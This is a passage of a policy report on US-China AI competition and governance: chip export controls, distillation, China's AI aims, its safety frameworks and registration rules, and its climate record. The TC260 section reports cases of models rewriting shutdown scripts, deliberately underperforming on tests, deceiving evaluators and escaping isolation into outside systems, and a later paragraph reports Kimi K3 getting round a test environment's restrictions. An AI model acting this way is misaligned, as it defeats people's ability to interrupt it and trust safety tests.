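|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Commerce Department restricts top AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and advanced chipmaking tools. Nvidia offers China the A800 and H800, which exchange data with other chips more slowly. |
| October 2023 | The department extends the limits to the A800 and H800. Nvidia designs the much slower H20. |
| December 2024 | The department restricts high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and adds about 140 entities to its list. |
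| January to May 2025 | The Biden administration issues limits on chip exports to most of the world. The Trump administration withdraws them before the main provisions take effect. |
| April to August 2025 | The Trump administration blocks the H20, then allows sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Trump agrees to sales of the H200, more than six times as fast as the H20, for a 25 per cent share. The department starts to consider licences case by case. |

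JPMorganChase attributes the 2025 shift in US policy partly to a change of aims. The Biden administration feared that China might reach AGI first, while Trump's officials put more weight on American companies' sales abroad. China's control of critical minerals also made Washington wary of provoking retaliation.

The US had allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China, but Beijing required Chinese companies to get approval before buying it. Graylin, writing in the spring of 2026, cites remarks by Lutnick suggesting that Nvidia had not yet sold any. By then both governments were limiting Chinese laboratories' access to American chips. Washington wanted to hold China back, and Beijing wanted to create demand for Huawei.

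### What the controls have done

Chinese laboratories have adapted to US export controls. DeepSeek trained the model behind R1 on about 2,000 H800s, chips Nvidia designed to comply with the first set of rules, and found ways to use them very efficiently. It reportedly trained its V4 model on Huawei chips, according to JPMorganChase. Some buyers have smuggled chips. Trade data that Epoch AI examined suggest that $3 billion worth reached China this way through Malaysia.

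Graylin considers the controls self-defeating. The model gap narrowed while Washington tightened them, and they gave Chinese companies a reason to develop substitutes. But Chinese laboratories might have caught up faster with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips, and restrictions on chipmaking tools take years to have their full effect. American companies have also kept their largest lead in compute. The controls seem likely to have delayed Chinese models and raised their development costs without preventing any particular capability.

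They have also affected China's bargaining position. As Huawei improves, American chips become less valuable as something Washington could offer in return for limits on AI. Graylin expects American leverage in negotiations generally to shrink as the two industries separate.

### The distillation dispute

Export controls on hardware don't stop ideas from crossing borders. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. This gives its model some of the same abilities for a fraction of the original cost, without access to the stronger model's parameters.

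In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The House committee, drawing on federal investigations, said major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect the models' answers. The Decoder reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already accused Moonshot of distilling one of Anthropic's models.

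Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026). They have a point, since American companies routinely use it on their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic object to customers who break their terms of service to build a competitor. Graylin adds that copying goes both ways, since the American company behind the programming tool Cursor built a model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. But the two cases are not equivalent, because Moonshot had published Kimi's parameters for others to use.

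It is unclear how much of China's progress depends on distillation. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason for the narrower gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Graylin points out that about half of the world's AI researchers come from China. Distillation cannot explain new methods that Chinese laboratories publish and others adopt. If the US official is right, better defences against fraudulent accounts should widen the gap within a year or so.

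Beijing has begun to protect its own technology. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licences. The commerce ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

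The draft would leave most of China's open-weight industry alone, but it would give officials a legal way to hold back a powerful model, a choice Chinese companies have mostly made for themselves until now. A government that intends to license model exports will also need to find out what the models can do, and an oversight body would want the same information.

### What the gap means for bargaining

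Treasury Secretary Bessent has said that China is willing to talk about AI because the United States leads. There is some logic to this, since the country that is behind has more to fear from what its rival may build next, and talks are one way to learn about it. The leader also has things to offer, such as chips or access to its models.

The opposite view is that a large lead makes agreement harder. A country that expects to win has little reason to accept limits, and its rival may suspect that any limits will make the current ranking permanent. On this view, a narrower gap encourages talks because Washington can no longer rely on staying ahead. The timing in 2026 fits this view at least as well as Bessent's. The two governments agreed on their AI dialogue in September, after GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had shaken American confidence. But much else happened that summer, including the break-in at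 Hugging Face, so the timing is weak evidence for either view.

Whether a deal would keep China behind depends on its terms. If neither country could increase its compute, China would stay behind, because the United States has several times more. If the deal instead capped the ability of models near the American frontier, American companies would have to stop while Chinese companies could catch up. Each country therefore has a reason to reject the rule that favors the other.

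In a close race, a country that holds back alone also risks losing much of its lead. If the American lead is six months, a three-month halt would use up half of it; on Graylin's estimate, it would use up all of it. The loss might be smaller, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. Without new ones to study or distil, they would probably slow down too, though nobody knows by how much.

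Graylin disputes that a lead of a few months is worth defending, because rivals copy software quickly and the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. That argument is weaker if AI speeds up AI research, because a small lead could then grow before the follower catches up. Much of the disagreement about pausing is over whether a small lead would grow in this way, and measuring the current gap can't settle that question.

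Each government can also find reasons to wait. American officials can expect their advantage in chips to matter more as training runs get larger, while Chinese officials can expect domestic chips and abundant electricity to erode it. If both expect to be stronger in two years, neither will hurry to sign an oversight agreement. The conflicting measurements make this worse, because American officials can quote CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap while Chinese officials quote a gap of 3 per cent.

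Which country is ahead matters less for dangers that arise once a model reaches a certain level of capability. After Zhipu published a model able to build complete cyber exploits, criminals anywhere could use it against either country. The House committee estimates that removing such a model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in compute. A six-month American lead gives American banks and power companies some time to repair their software first, but Chinese banks get less time unless American companies share the flaws they find.

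## What does Beijing want from AI, and does it fear losing control of it?

China's leaders mainly want AI to make the economy grow. They also want to preserve the Communist Party's control of information, strengthen the armed forces, end China's dependence on American technology and win influence among developing countries. Some of China's best-known scientists fear that AI will escape human control, and regulators have described that danger in more detail each year since 2024. But the government has used its legal power over AI companies mostly to police political content, and has set no limit on how powerful a model they may build.

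### Growth and stability

The State Council (2025), China's cabinet, set out the economic aim in its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, which covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and global cooperation. It wants smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) to reach a penetration rate above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030, when the "intelligent economy" should be "a major growth pole". The plan does not define the rate. Its smart devices include phones, cars and wearables, so much of the target could be met by people replacing their old phones.

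Singer's *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* lists the property crisis, an ageing population and weak consumer confidence among the problems that wider use of AI could ease. The head of the state planning commission has cited a projection that AI-related output will pass 10 trillion yuan (about $1.5 trillion) by 2030, according to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). A companion plan for manufacturing, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls for factories to make deep use of three to five general-purpose large models.

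Like the computing plans, "AI Plus" could mostly continue under a limit on training the most powerful models, because most of its uses depend on cheap, reliable models. Science may be an exception, since the State Council wants AI to speed up major discoveries and stronger models would help. China also has an economic reason to accept common technical standards, which make AI products easier to sell abroad.

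Concern for political stability gives Beijing reasons both to promote AI and to be wary of it. The State Council wants AI to help with public security, early warning of unrest and accidents, and the "precise identification of information" online. But Singer warns that rapid adoption could destroy jobs faster than the state can respond, especially for graduates, and youth unemployment already worries the party. During the four-day university entrance examination in 2025, Chinese technology companies had to switch off some AI functions across the country to prevent cheating. This was a small matter, but it showed that officials can get companies to disable AI functions nationwide.

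Concern for stability would be reason enough for Beijing to oppose foreign inspectors, because anyone who examined a Chinese model's training data and filters would learn a lot about what the party censors and how. Beijing could enforce an agreed limit at home more easily than most governments could, because it already expects companies to obey. The party might therefore accept a limit but refuse to let outsiders verify compliance.

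### Arms, chips and influence

Chinese planners publish very little about what they want from military AI. Chen Yixin, the state security minister, wrote in September 2026 that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A security ministry that believes this has equally good reasons to want limits on American models and to want a similar model of its own.

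China has supported some restraint in the use of military AI. Xi agreed with President Joe Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 a Chinese diplomat at the UN urged governments to avoid an arms race in military AI. Neither position requires China to show anyone its systems. Of China's interests, military strength is the most serious obstacle to an inspectorate, because the same data centres and models can serve civilians and soldiers. It is a much smaller obstacle to a hotline, which protects an army from its rival's mistakes.

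Self-reliance has become more urgent since the American chip controls. In March 2026 China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, the government's main programme for 2026 to 2030. The planners promise "extraordinary measures" to reduce dependence on foreign technology and demand "decisive breakthroughs" in chips, machine tools and basic software, according to Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*. Martin Chorzempa, an economist writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. He also found military metaphors, such as a call to "storm heavily fortified positions".

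Chinese officials have used financial incentives and pressure to promote domestic technology. The finance ministry has proposed treating domestic products as 20 per cent cheaper when government buyers compare bids, and some data centres that use Chinese chips have reportedly had their power costs cut by up to half. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress, reported that Chinese leaders pressed laboratories to use domestic hardware but had not applied the same pressure to how they train models.

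Beijing's pursuit of self-reliance makes it less willing to accept oversight that depends on foreign chips, software or monitoring equipment. The same goal could still make a bargain attractive if Washington relaxed its export controls in return. Chinese standard-setters already treat export controls as an AI safety issue, and their 2026 safety framework lists them as a risk alongside models that deceive their testers. Chinese negotiators would probably bring up chips even if an American delegation came to discuss only runaway AI.

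China's clearest reason to cooperate is its standing among developing countries. The State Council calls AI an "international public good", promises to help poorer countries build their own capabilities and wants the UN to be the main channel for global governance. After making such promises, China would lose credibility if it stayed out of a UN body with broad support. But it can maintain its standing by providing training courses, standards and open-source models, which developing countries may well value more than inspections of data centres in Beijing and California.

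### Does Beijing want AGI?

How much China would lose from a limit on frontier training depends partly on whether its leaders are trying to build AGI. This is disputed, and The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* argues that they aren't. The State Council's targets in "AI Plus" support this view, because they are for the use of AI throughout the economy and none are for AGI. Some prominent Chinese figures also argue for adoption. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, says China is interested in practical problems while Americans pursue philosophical ones. Gong Ke, who heads a research institute on AI strategy, thinks getting AI to everyone is more important than the grand narrative of AGI.

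Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, takes the opposite view and traces Beijing's pursuit of AGI back to the national AI plan of 2017 and a 2018 meeting of the Politburo, the party's senior leadership, at which Xi called for breakthroughs at the frontiers of AI. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". In Johnson's view, adoption and AGI support each other. Adoption brings in revenue and public support, which sustain frontier research, and the research gives China a capability that no foreign government can cut off.

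That is plausible, but much of the evidence for a central AGI programme is indirect. Xi did not use the term "AGI" in 2018, as Johnson acknowledges. Johnson also treats the 2027 and 2030 targets as benchmarks for "applied AGI", although the spread of smartphones and fairly simple agents would count towards them. Local governments use the Chinese term for general AI, but sometimes loosely. In 2023 Inner Mongolia held a competition in general AI applications that attracted more than 120 companies. Nobody had built AGI, so the organisers must have meant something closer to today's large models.

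The argument has since moved to one phrase in the 15th Five-Year Plan. Specialists translate it differently:

| Source | English wording |
|---|---|
| Qian | "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence" |
| AI Safety in China | "exploring pathways towards AGI development" |
| Trivium China | "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" |
| Johanna Costigan, in DigiChina | "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI" |

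The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, which English speakers can distinguish. Its first two characters mean "general" or "general-purpose", and the rest mean "artificial intelligence". A contributor to *china declares agi development to be a part of 5 year plan*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the term had appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and argued for the more modest translation, "general-purpose AI".

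Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* accepts that translation for 2017 but not for 2026. In the new plan, the next sentence mentions "general-purpose large models" separately, so the earlier term ought to mean something else. This is a good argument, and AGI is probably the better translation now. It shows that the planners have in mind something beyond current large models, but not that they mean a machine able to do nearly all intellectual work, let alone superintelligence.

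China's planners demand "decisive breakthroughs" in chips but want only to "explore" paths to AGI. Trivium China takes this as a sign that Beijing either doubts that building ever larger models is the only route or does not want to tie national strategy to a disputed concept. Costigan noticed that the premier's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year, does not mention AGI. Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". "AGI-pilled" is slang for people who expect AGI soon and think it will change everything.

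Company leaders are much bolder. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called AGI "a certainty" and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has talked openly of building AGI, and Zhang Peng of Zhipu described a route to it shortly before the company went public. Chinese executives, like those in California, have commercial reasons to talk this way. But Chinese academics without a commercial stake describe a similar route. Many of them expect AGI to require robots that act in the physical world, observe the results and learn from them. Zheng Nanning, a professor who shares this view, briefed the Politburo at its April 2025 session.

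Qian suspects that the robot theory appeals partly because it suits China, which has many factories and too few advanced chips. The theory also implies a slower path than the one American companies describe, in which AI takes over the coding and research needed to build its successor. Yet Chinese laboratories are also trying to automate this work, usually without mentioning AGI. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. The start-up MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was generating 80 per cent of its newly committed code.

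Beijing has set targets and deadlines for adopting AI, while it encourages AGI as a research goal. A cap on frontier training would therefore hurt Alibaba and DeepSeek more than it would hurt the "AI Plus" plan. But Beijing's priorities could change quickly if its leaders came to believe that an American company was about to build AGI. An agreement would also have to define its limits by something measurable, such as training compute or test results. If it banned "AGI" instead, the two governments would argue over what the Chinese term means, as translators already do.

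### What Chinese scientists have said

Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. At a conference in Shanghai in 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new species many times more powerful than humans and warned that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) also describes Yao's part in convening the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western experts have signed joint warnings. In 2025 Yao said that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people.

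Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, and told the UN Security Council that year that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term. At a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, Zeng said that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence from causing a catastrophe. Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, is usually more restrained, but helped write a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Xue told the Sanders panel that existing agreements on AI were fragmented and less effective than they should be.

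*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects many of these statements. MIRI wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, so it has a reason to choose the most encouraging ones. By contrast, CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers as largely seeing AI as powerful but governable.

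Still, Yao, Zeng and Xue have influence. Xi has publicly praised Yao's work in a letter. Xue chaired the committee that produced the science ministry's 2021 ethical norms, which included keeping AI under human control. The norms came out a year before ChatGPT and well before any American official proposed talks on the subject, so the concern did not begin as a response to Washington.

### The institute that does not test models

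In February 2025 the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) gave Yao, Xue, Zeng and others a joint platform. Its founders presented it as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The association brings together Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, CAICT and several other bodies, and uses a Tsinghua address and telephone number. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, appears to have close links to it.

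Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China in discussions abroad and advise the government at home. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not test frontier models itself. Its exact relationship to the government is unclear, although its leaders have credibly claimed official support. One member, a research centre under the industry ministry, had little previous connection to AI and has a branch that serves the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that the centre may provide administrative help or speak for industrial development.

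The arrangement gives foreign governments someone to talk to, which is useful for hotlines and scientific panels, but very little to inspect. Singer and colleagues think that Beijing backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions, and that its leading members are nonetheless worried. Officials may have set it up for diplomatic reasons and thereby strengthened the people in China who most want rules.

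### What the standards body has written

TC260, the committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, has published three versions of an AI safety framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The committee said in the first version, from September 2024, that nobody could rule out future AI acquiring outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control. A year later it added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control.

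*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) also highlights countermeasures in the second version, including "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations and keeping sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training data. TC260's response to the dangers of open-weight models was weaker. It warned that criminals could use them to train malicious models, but recommended little more than better assessment of the flaws that such models pass on.

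TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, is the first version to treat loss of control as partly a present problem. TC260 writes that AI has begun to accelerate its own development through "recursive self-improvement", and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of that development will exceed human control. It also warns that models may obtain system privileges without permission, deceive evaluators, hide their abilities and refuse instructions.

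A boxed passage describes cases from industry reports in which some models disabled or rewrote a shutdown script to finish a task, and others recognised a test and deliberately performed worse. In another case, which closely matches the July attack on Hugging Face, a model trying to improve its test score escaped isolation and broke into real outside systems. TC260 concludes that such behaviour challenges people's ability to interrupt AI and to trust safety tests. American safety researchers would agree with almost all of this.

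The same framework makes innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) of AI governance. TC260 wants China to study common international norms for catastrophic AI risks, and it names WAICO, which Beijing founded, as an authoritative platform for cooperation. The framework's principles do not mention foreign inspection. The framework has no legal force, though it often leads to rules that do. Four months after the first version, TC260 had drafted a list of the standards needed to carry it out, and China has since put into effect some of the listed standards on labelling AI-generated content.

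### Registration and safety review

China has had binding rules on AI since 2021, when it began to regulate the algorithms that recommend videos, news and products. Rules on deepfakes followed in 2022 and rules on generative AI in 2023. Under the 2023 rules, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public must first assess its safety and register it:

1. The company checks its training data, removes illegal material and prepares a bank of test questions.
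2. It tests the model and writes a safety assessment. TC260's 2024 standard calls for at least 1,000 test questions, with acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of them.
3. It submits the assessment to the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration, where officials can test the model themselves.
4. The national office reviews the case and adds approved services to a public register.

These tests mostly concern what a chatbot tells its users. The 2024 standard lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", and none of them is loss of control. Companies also have to register only the models they release to the public, so they can train a very powerful model and use it internally without going through the process. Some of the worst failures could occur during internal use.

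The system gives officials experience that an overseer would need. They know which companies offer large models, they have staff who examine those models, and companies are used to waiting for permission. Adding tests for cyber attacks, weapons or resistance to shutdown would be much easier than creating a licensing system from scratch. The planners intend to strengthen registration and security assessments by 2030. Yet the only specific AI dangers that the 15th Five-Year Plan names are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy, according to AI Safety in China.

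Regulators have started to deal with more autonomous systems. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and other bodies issued guidelines that tell developers of AI agents to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) describes an opinion from China's highest court under which victims must show that the provider of a generative AI program was at fault. According to the official commentary, developers' duty of care grows with the autonomy of their systems, and the standard is stricter for robots.

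China does not seem close to passing a comprehensive AI law. Angela Zhang, a law professor who contributed to the DigiChina forum, describes a "trigger-based" approach in which officials leave a new technology alone until a concrete problem appears, then act quickly. This has worked well enough for online shopping, but if a model might make copies of itself that no one could recall, the first visible problem could come too late. The approach also means that Chinese policy could tighten abruptly after a serious accident.

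### Is the talk cheap?

Sheehan and Singer argue that TC260 writes mainly for Chinese readers. It released the second framework at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before a UN meeting where China promoted a vague programme for spreading AI. Companies including Alibaba and Huawei helped draft it. The third version appeared at the same event a year later, and Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists research institutes and companies among that version's drafters too. The frameworks' language about human control is probably more than an easy way to look good at the UN, because a diplomatic gesture would not need so much technical work from firms that may later have to follow it.

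Chinese laboratories have also done some of the research that a government worried about AI would want. Their scientists have surveyed methods for keeping models aligned with human intentions and built SALAD-Bench, a set of tests that include whether models will help with weapons, cyber attacks and psychological manipulation. CAICT, the Beijing Academy and the Shanghai AI Laboratory all evaluate models, sometimes for content that embarrasses China and sometimes for dangers such as advice on making toxic chemicals. In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory published tests of Chinese and foreign models for self-replication, deception and other serious risks. None of the models had crossed the laboratory's red lines, though some had reached its warning level.

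There is less evidence about the companies that build the strongest models. Singer and colleagues could not always tell what the Chinese evaluations involved or how good they were, and Sheehan and Singer judged in late 2025 that China trailed the United States in testing for frontier risks. Much of the detailed public evidence about dangerous abilities in Chinese models comes from foreigners. In August 2026, for example, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got round the restrictions of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute. Foreign institutes can run such tests without Beijing's permission because the models' parameters are public, so China already accepts a kind of outside scrutiny after release.

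TC260's standards let developers commission safety assessments from third parties, and the committee expects outside researchers to audit open models. Anthropic has suggested placing independent monitors inside AI companies, but China has not proposed this for its own. Without such monitors or some other access before release, an overseer would not learn what a Chinese model could do until it was released.

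The strongest evidence against the view that Beijing fears losing control of AI is what it lets companies publish. TC260 wrote in September that AI was spreading the ability to carry out cyber attacks and that developers cannot repair every copy of an open model. Yet Chinese officials had not stopped Zhipu from publishing its model that can build exploits. They may have thought the benefits to Chinese defenders and to China's influence abroad were worth the risk, or their safety review may not have tested for exploits.

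Sheehan and Singer concluded in 2025 that Beijing gave more weight to development than to risk "in both rhetoric and practice". Beijing has since talked more about risk, but its practice has changed less. A binding test for dangerous abilities before release would be better evidence that Beijing fears losing control of AI than another framework would, because it would delay Chinese companies' releases and reduce their sales. China could introduce one through its existing registration system without waiting for an international agreement.

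## What does China's energy and climate record suggest about its cooperation?

China has met most of the international climate targets that have fallen due, but it chose those targets itself, and outsiders have done little to check its progress. Sceptics of AI cooperation cite Chinese energy policy as evidence that Beijing drops promises when they become inconvenient. Parts of the record support this view, especially a carbon target for 2021 to 2025 that China missed by a wide margin and then almost met on paper by changing how it measured emissions.

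### From Kyoto to Paris

The Kyoto Protocol, a United Nations (1997) treaty, set binding emissions targets only for industrialised countries. It aimed to cut their combined greenhouse gas emissions to at least 5 per cent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012, and it required outside experts to review their figures. Developing countries, including China, had general duties such as drawing up climate programmes, but the treaty ruled out "any new commitments" for them.

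China approved the Kyoto Protocol on 30 August 2002, according to United Nations treaty records. It gave up almost nothing by joining, and it stood to gain because the treaty let rich countries pay for emission cuts in poorer ones and count those cuts towards their own limits. Chinese companies accepted the independent auditors that each project required, and China became the largest seller of the resulting emission credits. China was therefore willing to let outsiders check individual sites when participation was voluntary and brought in money.

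In November 2009, shortly before the Copenhagen climate summit, China announced a target of cutting its carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of economic output, by 40 to 45 per cent from the 2005 level by 2020. The State Council called this "a voluntary action based on our own national conditions", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *China's climate pledge raises expectations for Copenhagen summit*. China could hit the target while its total emissions kept rising, because its economy was growing fast.

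At Copenhagen, American negotiators wanted other governments to be able to verify what China reported about its climate actions, and Secretary of State Hillary Clinton made US support for $100 billion a year in climate finance depend on more transparency. China objected to outside checks on actions it paid for itself. Premier Wen Jiabao, President Barack Obama and the leaders of India, Brazil and South Africa agreed on a compromise. China would verify its own actions and report every two years, and other countries could discuss the reports in "international consultations and analysis" that respected its sovereignty. Only projects with foreign funding would face international verification. In its letter to the UN the following January, China still described its measures as "autonomous domestic mitigation actions", according to Third World Network.

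In November 2014 Obama and Xi jointly announced their countries' next climate targets in Beijing. The United States would cut its emissions to 26 to 28 per cent below the 2005 level by 2025. China's CO2 emissions would peak around 2030, by which time about 20 per cent of its energy would come from non-fossil sources. Neither country's targets were legally binding, but the announcement weakened the old American complaint that China was exempt from climate action.

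The Paris Agreement of 2015 extended this approach to almost every country. Governments must submit pledges and report on them, but each decides what to promise and has no legal duty to meet its target. In its pledge, the Chinese government added a 60 to 65 per cent cut in carbon intensity by 2030. It said it was motivated by China's domestic needs, including energy and food security, and by a sense of responsibility for global governance.

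The Paris Agreement also increased checking somewhat. Outside experts now review every country's reports, though the agreement requires them to do so in a "non-intrusive, non-punitive manner". In 18 years China went from no outside review of its emissions to outside review of its reports, but no climate treaty has given inspectors a right to enter its power stations.

China stayed in the Paris Agreement when President Trump first took the United States out. In September 2020, less than two months before the American exit, Xi told the UN that China's emissions would peak before 2030 and that it would reach carbon neutrality, meaning no net CO2 emissions, before 2060. China's formal pledge in 2021 raised its 2030 goals to cutting carbon intensity by more than 65 per cent and getting around 25 per cent of its energy from non-fossil sources, according to Carbon Brief, a climate policy news site.

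Direct cooperation with Washington was more fragile. In August 2022, Beijing suspended bilateral climate talks for several months after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay in China Focus, Yaqi Li argues that this cooperation depended on leaders' support and shrank when Trump withdrew his. China maintained its own pledges through both interruptions. This suggests that a dispute over Taiwan could disrupt an AI hotline or dialogue even while China kept to AI limits it had set for itself.

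### Coal plants and solar panels

In April 2021 Xi promised to control coal power strictly and to reduce coal consumption gradually between 2026 and 2030. That autumn about 20 provinces ran short of electricity. Coal had become scarce and expensive, and many power companies were selling electricity at a loss because its price was regulated. Officials rationed power to factories and told mines to produce more. In 2022 they approved more than 100 gigawatts of new coal plants, about four times as much as in 2021 and the most since 2015.

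This is the sceptic's best example. When an international promise conflicted with maintaining the electricity supply, officials put the electricity supply first. They could do so without openly breaking the promise because "strictly control" sets no numerical limit.

China was also building wind and solar power faster than it had promised. It reached its 2030 target of 1,200 gigawatts in 2024, according to Myllyvirta and Schäpe in *China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, and the National Energy Administration announced in October 2026 that capacity had passed 2,000 gigawatts. Carbon Brief's *China's CO2 emissions have now been 'flat or falling' for 21 months* reported that solar output rose by 43 per cent in 2025 and wind by 14 per cent, while coal generation fell by 1.9 per cent. Chu (2026) reported in the Global Times article *China's coal-fired power share falls below 50% for first time* that coal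 provided 49.7 per cent of China's electricity in the first half of 2026, the first time its share had been below half.

China's CO2 emissions have been flat or falling since March 2024. Myllyvirta (2026) estimated in *China's quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid* that emissions in the third quarter of 2026 were 3.1 per cent lower than a year earlier, the largest quarterly drop since the Covid lockdowns of 2022. Solar, wind and nuclear output grew by more than twice as much as electricity demand. Not all of the fall was due to climate policy, because the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz reduced oil use and a construction slump cut emissions from steel and cement.

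Developers in China are still adding coal plants at near-record rates, although the average plant runs for fewer hours each year. Beijing seems to want the extra plants largely as insurance against power shortages like those of 2021. The number of new plants therefore overstates how much coal China will burn, but their owners will have a reason to resist deeper cuts in coal use.

The 15th Five-Year Plan is weaker on coal than Xi's earlier promise. Xi had spoken of a gradual reduction, but the plan's wording is "promoting the peaking of coal and oil consumption", which could mean a plateau. Myllyvirta and Schäpe also point out that it drops the previous plan's call for reasonable control of coal-power development.

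In September 2025, Xi announced China's first target for an absolute cut in greenhouse gas emissions, to 7 to 10 per cent below their peak by 2035. China also aims to have 3,600 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity by then. It did not specify the level of the peak, so a higher peak would make the emissions target easier to reach.

| Pledge or target | Set | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon intensity 40–45% below 2005 | 2009 | 2020 | Met: 48.4% |
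| Non-fossil energy about 15% of the total | 2009 | 2020 | Met: 15.9% |
| Forest stock up by 1.3 billion cubic metres | 2009 | 2020 | Met by 2014: 2.19 billion |
| Carbon intensity down 18% in five years | 2021 | 2025 | Missed: 12.4% on the old measure, 17.7% on the new one |
| Wind and solar capacity of 1,200 gigawatts | 2020 | 2030 | Met in 2024 |
| CO2 emissions to peak before 2030 | 2020 | 2030 | Pending: flat or falling since March 2024 |
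| Carbon intensity more than 65% below 2005 | 2021 | 2030 | Pending: off track on the old measure |
| Non-fossil energy about 25% of the total | 2021 | 2030 | Pending |
| Gradual reduction in coal consumption | 2021 | 2030 | Pending: the current plan seeks only a peak |
| Greenhouse gases 7–10% below the peak | 2025 | 2035 | Pending |
| Wind and solar capacity of 3,600 gigawatts | 2025 | 2035 | Pending: above 2,000 in October 2026 |
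| Carbon neutrality | 2020 | 2060 | Pending |

China set the 18 per cent target in its own five-year plan, not in a treaty. The target mattered internationally because it was a step towards the 2030 pledge.

### How China nearly met its 2025 target on paper

China's statisticians reported each year from 2021 to 2025 how far carbon intensity had fallen, and their figures add up to 12.4 per cent. In September 2025 Huang Runqiu, the environment minister, acknowledged that the targets had become "more challenging" because of the pandemic and trade tensions. In March 2026 the new five-year plan gave the reduction over the same period as 17.7 per cent. *China's new carbon metric leaves Germany-sized gap in its emissions* (Myllyvirta, 2026) examines the change.

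The revision also changes the estimate of China's emissions, because the two are linked:

emissions in 2025 ÷ emissions in 2020 = (1 − cut in carbon intensity) × (1 + economic growth)

The Chinese economy grew by about 30 per cent over the five years. A 12.4 per cent cut in emissions intensity means emissions rose by 14 per cent (0.876 × 1.30 = 1.14). With a cut of 17.7 per cent, they rose by only 7 per cent (0.823 × 1.30 = 1.07).

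Part of the difference has a legitimate explanation. The old measure counted CO2 from coal, oil and gas, whether burned or used to make chemicals, but not CO2 released by industrial processes such as cement-making. The new one appears to include industrial processes and leave out fossil fuels used as raw materials for chemicals. Cement output has fallen by 30 per cent, and some of the carbon in chemicals ends up in plastics rather than in the air. Ryna Cui, a researcher at the University of Maryland, told Carbon Brief that the coverage of China's climate goals was generally improving, but warned that inconsistent definitions left "room for manipulation".

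The change of scope explains only part of the revision. On the old measure, annual emissions rose by 1,430 million tonnes between 2020 and 2025. Myllyvirta estimates that the new scope should reduce the increase to about 1,070 million tonnes, but the official figure implies 690 million. The remaining difference of 380 million tonnes has no public explanation. Either the new measure leaves out some emissions, or the government is failing to record them.

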